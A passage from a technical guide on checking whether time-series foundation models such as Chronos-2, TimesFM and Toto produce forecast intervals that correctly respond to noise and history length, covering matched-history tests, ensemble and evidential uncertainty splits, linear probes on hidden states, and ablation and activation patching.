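| 20 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 1.67 |
| Unlimited | 1.645 |

A forecaster that treats the sample standard deviation as exact and always multiplies it by 1.645 to get a 90% interval covers only 79% of outcomes after five values. Dividing the context by its standard deviation doesn't correct this, because the table is already in those units. The model's layers still have to widen the normalised interval by 40% when the history shrinks from 100 values to 5.

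To make a matched pair, the experimenter gives the model a history of 100 values and then, separately, only the last five of them. Both contexts end with the same five values, so the recent past can't explain a difference between the forecasts. The sample standard deviations of the two contexts will differ by chance, so the experimenter should divide the width of each forecast by the standard deviation of its own context.

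The table assumes no prior knowledge of the mean or variance. A pretrained model may have learned from many series which combinations of mean and variance are common, in which case a half-width somewhat below 2.34 could be right. An inspector should therefore give more weight to whether the normalised width falls steadily towards 1.645 as the history grows than to its exact value at *n* = 5. If a model reads its input in patches of 32 values, it has to pad a history of five, and its forecast may also depend on how it handles the padding.

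### What tests on synthetic series have measured

Besides pure noise, Adler and colleagues tested an autoregressive synthetic series with a coefficient of 0.9 and standard normal noise scaled by 0.1. The foundation models again scored well on calibration and on the error of the median forecast.

These scores depend partly on the forecast's width, but they don't show whether the width responds to the history. In the autoregressive series, the correct standard deviation rises from 0.1 at the first step towards 0.23. A forecaster that ignored the history and always reported the long-run distribution would be perfectly calibrated. Over the main experiment's 64 steps, its median's average absolute error would be only about 4% higher than a perfect forecaster's, because the last observation gives almost no information about most of those steps. Looking at the first few steps separately would reveal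 the difference, since the long-run distribution is more than twice as wide as it should be at step 1.

Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, used matched histories to test Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. They used six generators, with six parameter values for each and 50 sets of noise draws. Each history and each forecast had 200 steps. They compared a statistic of the history, such as the slope or the dominant wavelength, with the same statistic of the single path that the model forecast. This test shows whether the forecast continues a pattern but, like Yang and colleagues' test with matched histories, doesn't measure the width of the forecast.

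Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 both preserved the wavelength of a noisy sine wave at all six settings. On a random walk with drift, Chronos-2 continued the drift more accurately than TimesFM-2.5, which underestimated it. Both models did worse when the series alternated between steady rises and falls. Chronos-2 lost the pattern when each phase lasted 50 steps or more, and TimesFM-2.5 lost it when each phase lasted 25 or more.

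Some of the other failures may come from the test. On autoregressive series, both models forecast nearly flat lines. Jander and colleagues estimated a higher dependence between neighbouring values in these forecasts than in the history, which they interpret as a bias towards overestimating persistence. But when the true coefficient is 0, the correct median is a flat line, whose coefficient is undefined, and any small, smooth deviation from that line produces an estimate near 1. The test compares a noisy history with a central forecast that should contain no noise. Comparing the history with a sampled trajectory would avoid this. The same objection applies to their experiment with fractional Brownian motion, a generalisation of the random walk, where they found the forecasts too smooth.

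In another experiment, the history may have been too short to show the pattern. The series builds up until it crosses a threshold and then drops to zero. With the settings Jander and colleagues give, it rises by about 0.24 per step, so it needs about 208 steps to reach a threshold of 50. A history of 200 steps would then contain no drop, and no forecaster could work out the threshold from it. TimesFM-2.5's forecasts no longer followed the pattern at thresholds of 50 and above. Whether that is a fault depends partly on the forecast's width, because a forecast that allowed for a drop at many possible times would be reasonable. Jander and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity for the alternating series, where longer phases also mean fewer visible changes of direction.

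Their autoregressive histories would also be suitable for testing interval width. The noise has variance 1 at every coefficient, so the correct width for the first step is always 2.56. For steps far ahead, the correct width ranges from 2.56 at a coefficient of 0 to 12.9 at 0.98. A model that only scaled its intervals with the spread of the history would get the first step's width wrong, even if it did well at later steps.

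ProbRes, a method that adds intervals to a point forecaster, comes closer to the GARCH case. It first trains a network to predict the mean and calculates the errors. A second network predicts the logarithm of the next squared error from the previous ones, which gives an estimate of the current volatility. ProbRes then divides the past errors by their estimated volatility. To simulate a future, it draws at random from these normalised errors and multiplies each by the volatility forecast for its step.

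Wang and colleagues tested this on 7,200 values from a GARCH process with a constant of 15, a shock weight of 0.4 and a persistence of 0.5. They combined three point forecasters with ProbRes and three other interval methods, including a bootstrap that resamples past errors without adjusting for volatility. They trained the forecasters on the series itself, so the results don't concern pretrained models.

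| | CRPS | Error in the coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| ProbRes | 0.827–0.831 | 0.017–0.019 |
| Bootstrap | 0.834–0.838 | 0.034–0.046 |
| Quantile regression | 0.837–0.850 | 0.031–0.048 |

The ranges cover the three point forecasters. The gap in CRPS between ProbRes and the bootstrap is less than 1%, well within the reported margins of error. ProbRes may still have tracked the volatility, because CRPS is insensitive to errors in it. In the earlier example, a forecaster that still reported the long-run variance of 1 after a shock of 3 would have intervals 25% too narrow, but its expected CRPS would be 0.771, less than 2% above the correct forecaster's 0.757. Wang and colleagues generated the data, so they could have run a much more sensitive test by comparing the predicted volatility with the true value at every step.

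Wang and colleagues drew the shocks from a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has a variance of 5/3. Unless they rescaled these draws to a variance of 1, the expected variance of the series grows without limit, because 0.4 × 5/3 + 0.5 is more than 1. This could produce occasional enormous values, which would help explain why their interval scores varied so much between repetitions. With a DLinear forecaster, for example, ProbRes scored 7.4 with a margin of error of 2.4.

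Because ProbRes uses the logarithm of the squared error, another matched pair worth testing has last errors of 0.3 and 0.01. The logarithm falls from −2.4 to −9.2 between them, but in the GARCH example the next variance falls only from 0.909 to 0.900. A volatility network that had learned a linear relationship between the logarithms of the squared error and the variance would narrow the interval far too much after an unusually small error.

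### Splitting the variance into two parts

Some methods report noise uncertainty and model uncertainty separately. The example with the unknown mean shows how such estimates should behave. The noise part is σ², and the model part is σ²/*n*:

| Noise standard deviation | Length of history | Noise part | Model part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Changing the length of the history should change only the model part. Increasing the noise mainly increases the noise part, but it also increases the model part, because a noisier history gives a less precise estimate of the mean. The ratio of the noise part to the model part stays at *n*, so the noise test should check that ratio. A test that required the model part to stay fixed would reject a correct method.

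An ensemble is a set of networks that developers train separately, usually from different random starting weights. If network *k* forecasts a mean μₖ and a variance σₖ², the variance of the combined forecast is

total variance = average of σₖ² + variance of the μₖ

The first term estimates the noise, and the second, which measures how much the networks' means disagree, estimates model uncertainty. If three networks forecast means of 9, 10 and 11, each with a variance of 1, the total variance is 1 + 0.67 = 1.67.

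For pretrained forecasters, this split can fail the history test even if every network is perfect. Suppose each network has learned from many short series to forecast independent values with an unknown mean. After four values, every network forecasts the sample average as the mean and 1.25 as the variance. Because the networks agree, the formula gives a noise part of 1.25 and a model part of 0. With 100 values, the noise part falls to 1.01 and the model part stays at 0. The total is right both times, but the longer history reduces the noise part when it should reduce the model part.

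This is because the ensemble's disagreement reflects uncertainty about the networks' weights, whereas the short history leaves uncertainty about this particular series. Real networks are imperfect and may well disagree more after short histories, but the method doesn't ensure that their disagreement equals 0.25. Ensemble disagreement is better suited to detecting series unlike those in the training data, for which the networks may have learned different rules.

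If developers train the ensemble on the series itself, the history is also the training data. Different starting weights don't make the networks disagree in this example, because every network that minimises the squared error predicts the same sample average. Training each network on a random resample of the data makes them disagree. With four values, the expected variance of the resampled averages is 0.19, about three quarters of the correct 0.25.

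Dropout sampling switches off a random selection of a single network's units on each pass and treats the passes as members of an ensemble. In a very simple case, the disagreement between passes doesn't reflect uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster has one unit, which outputs a mean of 3. Dropout switches the unit off 10% of the time and scales it up to 3.33 otherwise, to keep the average at 3. The variance between passes is then 1, whether the forecaster learned the mean from 4 values or from 100. Adding 7 to every value would raise the variance to 11.1, although the uncertainty hasn't changed. In larger networks, training can shape how the output reacts to missing units, so the estimate may be more informative, but the matched test is needed to find out.

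Both methods also multiply the cost of a forecast. Chatzis and Papadoulas (2026), in *Lévy Attention*, propose reading two quantities from a single pass instead. Their model forecasts irregularly timed series with an attention layer, which compares the requested time with each observation and averages the observations according to how well they match. The first quantity, called evidence, is the total strength of the matches. The second, called disagreement, is the spread of the matched values. The model's uncertainty is approximately

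√(disagreement / evidence)

This has the same form as σ/√*n*, the standard error of an average. More noise should increase the disagreement, and more relevant observations should increase the evidence. But a trend or cycle among the matched values also increases the disagreement, so it reflects more than noise. The quantities are in the layer's internal units, and Chatzis and Papadoulas use validation data to convert them into interval widths.

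The disagreement signal ranked forecasts by error better than 20 passes of dropout in every training run, on one dense and one sparse benchmark. The evidence signal was uninformative about error on dense data but strongly informative on sparse data. This is expected from the formula for an unknown mean, where going from 4 to 8 observations reduces the predictive variance by 10%, but going from 100 to 200 reduces it by only 0.5%. A good ranking doesn't show that the two signals separate noise from model uncertainty, because either can cause large errors.

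### Evidential regression and ProbFM

Evidential regression trains a single head to output both estimates. The head treats the mean μ and variance σ² of the next value as uncertain, and outputs four numbers, γ, λ, α and β, to describe them:

σ² ~ inverse-gamma(α, β)

μ ~ normal(γ, σ²/λ)

γ is the point forecast. The two estimates follow from the distributions:

noise estimate = β/(α − 1)

model estimate = β/((α − 1)λ)

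The ratio between them is λ, so λ corresponds to *n* in the example. It should be 4 after four independent values with a known variance, and 100 after 100 values. Doubling the noise should raise β and leave λ unchanged.

*ProbFM* proposes a transformer foundation model with this head. Its loss has three main parts. The first is the negative log-likelihood of the outcome. The second is a penalty equal to the size of the error times (α + λ − 2), which discourages high confidence where errors are large. The third is the difference between the actual and intended coverage of the intervals. The method also scales down the head's evidence during the first 10% to 20% of training to prevent early overconfidence.

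The main difficulty is that the likelihood can't determine λ. Averaging over the uncertain μ and σ² gives a Student-t distribution for the outcome, with 2α degrees of freedom and a squared scale of

β(1 + 1/λ)/α

A Student-t distribution has only three parameters, but the head outputs four numbers. Any λ and β with the same value of β(1 + 1/λ) give the same forecast and the same likelihood. With α = 5, for example:

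| λ | β | Noise estimate | Model estimate | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.95 | 1.24 | 0.01 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.25 |

Only the second row is the correct split after four values, but scoring each outcome separately can't distinguish it from the others, however many outcomes there are. The coverage term doesn't help, because the three rows also have identical intervals. As written, that term also can't guide gradient-based training unless the software uses a smoothed version, because it counts the outcomes inside the interval, and a tiny change in the interval almost never changes the count.

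The penalty therefore determines the split. It pushes λ down, towards the values in the third row and beyond, where nearly all the variance counts as model uncertainty, and it pushes harder where errors are larger. Large errors often occur where the model has learned little, so one could argue that this effect is intended, but they also occur where the series is noisy. Raising the noise could therefore lower λ, whereas the matched test requires λ to stay the same.

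*ProbFM* doesn't report such a test, or any results for the proposed transformer. Its experiments use a much smaller recurrent network with 32 hidden units, which forecasts the next daily return of a cryptocurrency from the previous 50. This choice allows a fair comparison, because every method uses the same network and only the head and loss differ. On Bitcoin, the evidential head did poorly:

| | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width of 95% intervals | CRPS | Correlation of uncertainty with error |
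|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential head | 46% | 3.9 | 2.65 | 0 |
| Gaussian head | 95% | 15.2 | 2.21 | 0.12 |

The total variance was therefore far too small, however it was split. An error in the loss could be one cause. *ProbFM* gives a formula that divides the squared forecast error by λ, whereas the Student-t likelihood multiplies it by λ. This may be only a misprint. But if the software contains the same formula, training can keep lowering that part of the loss by raising λ and shrinking β, which narrows the intervals until the penalty outweighs the gain.

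The software may also have compared some forecasts with the returns of the wrong currency. The evidential model's typical error was 3.6% a day for USD Coin, which is designed to stay at one dollar, but at most 0.5% for Ether, a volatile currency. Even the Bitcoin results are therefore uncertain.

*ProbFM* presents its trading results as evidence that the split is useful, but swapping the noise and model estimates would not change either of its trading strategies. The basic strategy uses only the sign of the predicted return to decide whether to buy or sell, and the second skips the trades with the highest total uncertainty. The evidential model had the best risk-adjusted return on Bitcoin and on 4 of the 10 other currencies.

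### Finding the split in sampled trajectories

The information missing from the evidential likelihood is how future values vary together. In the example with the unknown mean, all future values share the same mean. If the true mean is higher than the sample average, they will all tend to be higher than forecast. The covariance between any two of them is therefore exactly the model part, σ²/*n*, and their correlation is

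(σ²/*n*) / (σ² + σ²/*n*) = 1/(*n* + 1)

This correlation is 0.2 after 4 values and about 0.01 after 100, and it doesn't depend on the noise level. An evidential head could learn λ from it if the loss scored several future values jointly, with one shared mean.

An inspector can use the same fact to test any model that samples whole trajectories, without adding a special head. The first step is to generate independent values around a constant mean, give the model four of them, and average each sampled trajectory over 64 steps. With noise of variance 1, the variance of these averages should be

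1/4 + 1/64 = 0.27

If the model's future values were independent of each other, the variance would be only 0.02, even if its forecast had the correct width at every step. A hundred trajectories are enough to distinguish the two cases. Repeating the test with 100 observed values should reduce the variance to about 0.03, and doubling the noise should multiply it by four. The test needs a series of independent values, because neighbouring values in an autoregressive series are correlated even when the process is known exactly.

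This test doesn't work for models like TiRex that output only quantiles for each step, even if their hidden states represent noise and model uncertainty separately.

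## Read uncertainty from hidden states

When a model outputs only quantiles, an inspector can look for information about uncertainty in the hidden states themselves. The usual tool is a linear probe, which predicts a chosen target as a weighted sum of the entries of a hidden state *h*:

prediction = *w* · *h* + *b*

The inspector fits *w* and *b* on some series, leaving the forecaster's own parameters unchanged, and tests the predictions on other series. The usual score is

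R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always predicting the mean)

A perfect probe scores 1, a useless one scores about 0, and one that does worse than the mean has a negative score.

### Choose what to predict

In a synthetic series, the probe's target can be the true noise level or, if the noise changes, the volatility at the end of the context. In a real series both are unknown, so the probe has to predict the size of the next forecast error instead. Even an excellent probe scores low on this target, because most of the variation in error size is random. In the earlier example of calm and rough days, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, a probe that recovered the standard deviation exactly would have an R² of only 0.26.

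A fourth possible target is the width that the model reports. If a quantile head is linear, the normalised width is a weighted sum of the values in the last hidden state, so a probe there is guaranteed to succeed. Success is more informative for a model that produces a number in several steps. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) studied the language model Llama-2-7B as a forecaster. It writes each number digit by digit, so users normally have to sample many complete numbers to find the spread. They drew 100 samples per series and trained small neural networks to predict seven quantiles of these samples from hidden states computed before the first digit.

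The predicted distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles correlated strongly with the distance computed from the model's samples. Piskorz and colleagues divided each distance by its own median, which may explain some of this correlation. The two medians were nearly equal, and ratios with nearly the same denominator rise and fall together even if their numerators are unrelated. The target was also the model's own spread, which may be far from the true uncertainty.

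### Fit and test the probe

1. Run the forecaster on each series and record the hidden states at every layer.
2. Reduce each layer's hidden states to one vector, for example by averaging over positions or taking the last position.
3. Fit one probe per layer on the training series.
4. Choose the layer with the best score on a second set of series, the validation set.
5. Test that probe once on a third set.

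The three sets must contain different series, not just different stretches of the same series. Otherwise, the probe can learn to identify a series and output its memorised noise level.

Choosing the layer by its test score would inflate the reported score. If 39 probes are equally good but their test scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best will score about 0.06 above the average. Using only the last layer avoids this problem but can miss information. *Aionoscope* (Chemeris, Jin and Balestriero, 2026) probed 37 pretrained systems on synthetic series at three levels of difficulty. For continuous properties such as frequency and noise level, the best layer was not the last one in 88 of the 111 combinations of system and difficulty.

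Averaging hidden states over positions can also remove information about current volatility. If each position described only the noise in its own part of the context, a series that went from calm to rough would have the same average as one that went from rough to calm, although the first needs a much wider forecast. The last position is therefore a better choice for measuring current volatility.

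### Normalisation leaves only relative noise

If a model normalises its input and discards the scale *s*, multiplying a series by 10 doesn't change the hidden states. No probe can then recover the noise level in original units, however well the network represents noise.

For such a model, the probe should predict the relative noise σ/*s*, and this ratio has to vary between the test series. In the simplest synthetic series, pure noise with mean zero, σ/*s* is nearly the same at every noise level, so the probe has almost no variation to predict.

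An inspector who needs the noise in original units can give the probe the scale as an extra input, because

log σ = log(σ/*s*) + log *s*

The baselines then need the same input, because the scale alone can produce a high score. If *s* and σ/*s* vary independently and evenly on a log scale, with *s* covering a factor of 1,000 between series and σ/*s* a factor of 10, then log *s* alone predicts log σ with an R² of 0.90.

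### Give the variance baseline squared inputs

The network computes its hidden states from the input window, so they can't contain more information about a particular series than the window does. A probe can only show that the network has put a quantity into a form that a weighted sum can recover. To judge how much the network contributed, we need to know how easily simpler methods recover the same quantity from the window.

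A linear probe on the raw values is a misleading baseline for variance. If the noise is symmetric around zero, flipping the sign of every value in a series gives an equally likely and equally noisy series, but it also flips the sign of any weighted sum of the values. The weighted sum therefore averages zero at every noise level, and the probe's R² is about 0. In *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility*, a linear map of raw returns had an R² near 0 for log-volatility, but 0.89 when a nonlinear normalisation step followed the map.

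The average of the squared values estimates the variance of 128 independent normal values with a typical error of 12.5%. A fair baseline should include such squares, or their logarithm if the target is log σ. In a series with a cycle, squared values mostly measure the cycle. Subtracting values one full cycle apart removes it, and the squares of these differences average twice the noise variance.

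In *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026) show how much a result can depend on the baseline. They trained linear classifiers to sort windows of 128 values into four classes: a shift in the mean, a shift in the variance, a trend, or no change. They measured performance with macro-F1, which gives each class a score that falls with both missed and false detections, then averages the four scores. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing on this task scores about 0.25.

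| Strength of the change | Chronos-2 hidden states | Summary statistics | Statistics plus slope, differences and autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.924 | 0.959 | 0.975 |
| 0.25 | 0.680 | 0.501 | 0.617 |
| 0.12 | 0.396 | 0.323 | 0.384 |

Simple statistics did better than Chronos-2 on strong changes but worse on weaker ones. Choi and colleagues conclude that pretrained models capture weak changes better than handcrafted statistics do. However, none of their statistics compares the spread in the two halves of the window, which is the obvious way to find a variance shift. At strength 0.25, the standard deviation of the noise typically rises from 0.056 to 0.085 halfway through the window. Comparing the halves after removing the autocorrelation would detect about 95% of such shifts, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The advantage of Chronos-2 could shrink or disappear against a baseline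 that includes this comparison.

### What each control excludes

Each control tests a different explanation for a high probe score.

| Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on summary statistics, including squares | Simple features of the input already reveal the target |
| Stronger models trained on the raw window | The target is easy to learn from the input |
| The same network with random weights | The architecture and normalisation make the target readable without any training |
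| Shuffled labels | The probe fits accidental patterns, or unequal class sizes raise the score |

A network with random weights is an especially important control when reading variance from hidden states. Many networks contain units that output max(0, *z*), where *z* is a weighted sum of the inputs. If *z* is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average output is 0.40σ, so the average of many such units tracks the noise level even in an untrained network. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) cites a finding by Heap and colleagues that untrained transformers can also yield seemingly interpretable features.

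Shuffled labels are most useful as a check when the training set is small, because a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels exactly if the hidden state has more entries than there are training series. Training the probe on shuffled labels and testing it on real ones shows what score to expect by chance.

### How well probes recover noise from pretrained models

*On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* trained linear probes at every layer of Chronos and MOMENT, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of a series. Each synthetic series contained one of seven concepts: dependence on the previous value, a level shift, a random walk, a sum of sine waves, a sine wave with a distorted time axis, a trend, or a variance shift. Chronos had lower probe errors than MOMENT for all seven. In most cases the error stopped falling by about the second layer, but for variance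 shifts it kept falling in later layers. The sum of sine waves and the sine wave with a distorted time axis were the hardest to recover.

The late improvement suggests that detecting a change in noise takes more computation than detecting a trend. But a variance shift has three parameters: the noise levels before and after the change, and the time of the change. The study's plots of the hidden states for this concept are organised by time, and a network could locate the change precisely without representing the new noise level, which the forecast width depends on. The study also includes no probe on the raw input and no random-weight control. It plots squared errors by layer, and their size depends on the units of each parameter, so comparing layers for one concept is safer than comparing concepts.

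Probes trained on single concepts performed worse on series that combined two, which the study attributes to interference. Yet in most layers, the hidden state for a combined series had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the sum of the two separate hidden states. These results seem to conflict, but both could occur if all hidden states share a large common component. For example, if each hidden state is the same vector of length 10 plus a vector of length 1 in its own random direction, the sum of any two has a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with any third, whatever series they came from. A probe depends on the small individual parts, where interference would matter. Subtracting the average hidden state before computing the similarity would test this explanation.

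Interference would make uncertainty harder to probe in practice, because real noise usually comes with trends and cycles. Chemeris and colleagues tested such mixtures by combining up to three components from a set of 14 that included three kinds of noise. They then trained linear probes on hidden states averaged over positions. The following scores are for mixtures of three components, using each system's best layer.

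| Property | R², median system | R², best system |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a sine wave | 0.907 | 0.968 |
| Amplitude of a sine wave | 0.349 | 0.938 |
| Standard deviation of Gaussian noise | 0.203 | 0.752 |
| Standard deviation of random-walk steps | 0.184 | 0.868 |

The best scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the same data used to select the system and layer. They still show that recovering the noise level from a mixture is possible, although most systems did it poorly.

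Normalisation is a likely reason for the failure. It leaves frequency unchanged but removes the absolute size of a wave or of the noise, and the targets were in original units. The amplitude of a logarithmic trend seems to be an exception, with a median R² of 0.891, but much of that score could come from recovering its sign. The amplitude ranges from −2 to 2, and a probe that recovered only the sign would score 0.75. A noise level has no sign, so a probe for it can't gain accuracy this way. Repeating the test with relative noise as the target would show how much of the failure comes from normalisation and how much from the other components or the averaging over positions.

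It is also unclear whether the hidden states did better than simple statistics. A baseline of statistics from successive parts of the window had an average R² between 0.27 and 0.53 over all 34 properties, depending on series length. Chronos-2 averaged 0.365, TimesFM 0.381 and Toto 0.552. These averages don't show how the baseline did on noise alone. Chemeris and colleagues regard a success as stronger evidence than a failure, since the information may be present in a form that this probe can't extract.

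### The audit of Toto

Mavani and colleagues applied a much fuller set of controls to Toto, using real measurements from computer systems in the Benchmark of Observability Metrics (BOOM). BOOM contains 2,807 series, many with several variables measured together. They split the series into training, validation and test sets in five different ways, with 500 training series each time. Toto received windows of 1,024 observations, divided into patches of 64.

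The probes' main targets were four labels from the benchmark's records: sampling cadence (short or medium intervals), metric type (gauge, rate or distribution), domain (application usage, infrastructure or database) and number of variables (in four groups). The probes could use any of 39 combinations of layer and position, selected on the validation set.

As input baselines, Mavani and colleagues fitted a linear probe to six statistics of the last patch and trained four stronger models on the whole window. Three of the four were neural networks, and the other was a set of decision trees using 15 features. They also tested Toto with random weights and with its trained layers in the wrong order. The table gives the average macro-F1 on the test sets.

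| Label | Toto | Six statistics | Best raw-window model | Random weights | Layers reordered | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling cadence | 0.766 | 0.409 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.567 | 0.486 |
| Metric type | 0.545 | 0.347 | 0.498 | 0.398 | 0.420 | 0.321 |
| Domain | 0.484 | 0.371 | 0.482 | 0.362 | 0.394 | 0.317 |
| Number of variables | 0.471 | 0.635 | 0.961 | 0.250 | 0.428 | 0.217 |

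For cadence and metric type, Toto's hidden states beat every baseline in all five divisions of the data. For domain, decision trees did as well as the hidden states, though the hidden states would have appeared to succeed there too if the only controls had been the six statistics and random weights. For cadence, the hidden states lead the six statistics by 0.357 but the best raw-window model by only 0.133. The lead over the six statistics may be larger partly because they describe only the last 64 observations.

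Toto's hidden states came from extensive pretraining, while the raw-window models learned each label from 500 series and might catch up with more training data. The cadence result therefore shows that pretraining made the label easier to read, but not that the information was hard to find in the window.

The result for the number of variables shows how the choice of hidden states can affect a probe's score. The selected probe used an average over all variables, which contains no explicit count, whereas the neural baselines received the count almost directly. Even the decision trees, which didn't receive the count, scored 0.663. Mavani and colleagues consider the averaging one of several possible causes.

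Labels can also be correlated, so a probe for one may partly detect another. To check this, the cadence test was repeated using only infrastructure gauges. Toto scored 0.697, random weights 0.586 and the six statistics 0.485. The metric-type result also held within a single domain and cadence. These tests had only 11 to 26 test series per class and did not include the raw-window models.

MOMENT showed a similar pattern in a test with fewer controls. Its hidden states were better than those of a model with random weights for cadence, metric type and domain in all five divisions, but the margins were only 0.03 to 0.08.

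None of these labels measures uncertainty. The closest target in the audit was the burstiness of the next patch, meaning the relative size of its largest deviation. Toto's probe had an R² of 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the six statistics, so pretraining gave no visible advantage. The low scores are not necessarily a failure, because burstiness is partly unpredictable.

Mavani and colleagues nevertheless used this probe in the exchange described at the start. At the last layer, they blended donors' hidden states into those of 40 calm series per division, and compared the effects of bursty donors with those of randomly chosen ones.

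| Share of the donor's hidden state | Cases where the bursty donor gave the burstier forecast |
|---|---|
| 25% | 48% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 100% | 39% |

The bursty donor raised the probe's reading more than the random donor in 65.5% of cases. Because the probe is linear, this figure is the same at every blend and depends only on the probe's readings for the two donors. In about a third of cases, the exchange didn't push the reading in the intended direction, so the manipulation was weak, as one would expect from a probe with an R² of 0.106.

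In the audit, Mavani and colleagues calculated the forecast's burstiness from the median of 16 sampled futures, which is a larger problem for anyone interested in uncertainty. If a model predicts a burst but not its timing, its forecast should widen, but the median may hardly move. The exchange could therefore have widened Toto's intervals without affecting the measured burstiness. Calculating the interval width from the samples, preferably more than 16 of them, would have tested this.

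Mavani and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the bursty and random donors for Toto. For MOMENT, they matched donors on recent statistics, the number of variables and the other labels. The probe again moved as intended, in 59% of cases, but the bursty donors gave the lower forecast error in only 37% to 41%. The MOMENT test measured forecast error rather than burstiness, so it doesn't repeat the Toto test exactly.

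Both tests also compared two altered forecasts with each other rather than with the original forecast. For a future test, Mavani and colleagues recommend matched donors, sham exchanges, several measures of the forecast, and a change that leaves the rest of the context intact. They say their result is compatible with *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (2024), which steered forecasts using trends and seasonal patterns.

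A probe may also fail on data unlike its training series. Mavani and colleagues trained one on Toto's hidden states to predict how strongly the variables in a series would shift in the same direction, then applied it unchanged to other benchmarks. Its average R² was −0.94 on one collection and −17.7 on another, where its squared error was almost 19 times that of predicting the mean. They did not train a new probe on those series, so Toto may still represent the property there. A noise probe fitted to synthetic series carries the same risk when applied to real ones.

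The audit covers one collection of data, and Mavani and colleagues don't know whether Toto's pretraining data overlapped with it.

### What a successful probe permits one to say

An inspector can say that pretraining made relative noise easier to read at a layer if a probe there recovers it from unseen series better than three baselines do: squared input features, a model trained on the raw window, and a probe on the same network with random weights. This conclusion applies to series like those tested, which should vary noise and level independently so that the probe can't infer one from the other.

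The result would not show that the width depends on this information or that the width is correct. It would also provide little evidence about model uncertainty, which depends on the length of the history as well as the noise. A probe can often recover that length from the padding at the start of a short context, even in an untrained network, so recovering it does not show that the model has computed how much wider its forecast should be.

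Comparing the probe with the reported quantiles can show whether the hidden states contain information that the output leaves out. The inspector takes forecasts with nearly the same normalised width, splits them into two groups by the probe's reading of relative noise, and counts the outcomes inside the intervals in each group. Forecaster B's interval never changes. If its hidden states did distinguish calm days from rough ones, its 90% intervals would cover nearly all outcomes where the probe's reading was low and only 80% where it was high. If coverage is the same in both groups, the probe adds no information about the spread beyond what the width already reflects. This test also works on real series if the probe is trained to predict the size of the next error relative to *s* and the inspector counts outcomes only in series that the probe was not trained on.

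## Alter hidden states and see whether the width follows

A probe can recover information from a hidden state even if the forecast's width doesn't depend on that information. To test whether it does, an inspector can edit the hidden state and compare the forecasts before and after. Unlike a change to the input, this edit leaves the scale *s* unchanged, so any change in the width must come from the network.

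### Measure the centre and the width separately

A single score such as CRPS shows that an intervention made the forecast better or worse, but not what happened to the width. Suppose the outcomes are standard normal and the model forecasts a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation σ. The expected CRPS is

E|*D*| − σ/√π

where *D* is normal with mean *m* and variance 1 + σ². For the correct forecast this is 0.564. Three quite different interventions would raise it by the same amount:

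| Effect of the intervention | Width | Coverage of the 80% interval | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 80% | 0.564 |
| Doubles the spread | 5.13 | 99% | 0.656 |
| Cuts the spread to about a third | 0.83 | 32% | 0.656 |
| Shifts the centre by about 0.57 | 2.56 | 73% | 0.656 |

An inspector who saw only the rise from 0.564 to 0.656 couldn't tell whether the intervention had widened the forecast, narrowed it or left its width alone. It is therefore better to report two numbers:

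change in centre = (new median − old median) / old width

change in width = log(new width / old width)

Doubling the spread gives 0 for the first number and 0.69 for the second, and shifting the centre by 0.57 gives 0.22 and 0. If the model samples its forecasts, using the same random draws before and after the intervention removes much of the sampling error from both numbers.

### Remove a component or exchange it

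Ablation removes the contribution of one component of the network, such as a layer, a neuron or an attention head. (An attention head moves information between positions and is unrelated to the output head.) The experimenter can set the component's output to zero or to its average over many series. Zero may be far from anything the component normally produces, so the forecast can get worse just because later layers receive unfamiliar input. The average is usually better for studying width because it keeps the component's typical contribution and removes only the variation between series.

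A change in width after an ablation doesn't yet show that the component carried information about the noise. For that, the experimenter has to repeat the ablation on matched histories that differ only in their noise. Take the sine wave whose noise rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and suppose the model's widths are correct before any ablation. Removing two different attention heads might give these results:

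| | Width, noise 0.1 | Width, noise 0.2 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.26 | 0.51 | 1 |
| One head removed | 0.36 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Another head removed | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Both ablations widen the forecast for the quieter history by the same amount. In the middle row, the width still doubles when the noise doubles, so the ablated head contributed only a constant factor. In the last row, the width barely responds to the noise, and the remaining response of 0.04 is what normalisation alone would produce.

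An exchange, which researchers often call activation patching, tests whether a component is enough to change the width. The experimenter runs the model on the noisier history, saves the component's output, and inserts it while the model processes the quieter one. The share of the difference that the component transfers is

log(*W*ₑ/*W*₁) / log(*W*₂/*W*₁)

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the normalised widths for the quieter and noisier histories and *W*ₑ is the normalised width after the exchange. If the widths are 0.26 and 0.51 and the exchange gives 0.36, the component transfers about half of the difference. Matched histories are important here because otherwise the donor may differ in more than its noise, as in the Toto exchange.

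An exchange is informative only if it replaces a small part of the state, such as one position or one attention head. If the experimenter replaces the hidden states at every position of a layer, all later layers receive what they received for the noisier history, so the whole difference transfers by construction, unless some information bypasses that layer. As a control, the experimenter can insert the same component from another quiet history with different random draws, which should leave the width roughly unchanged.

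### Components that can be removed without harm

Ablation can also miss a component that matters. If two attention heads each estimate the noise and a later layer uses the larger estimate, removing either head may leave the forecast's width unchanged, even though removing both would stop the width from responding to noise.

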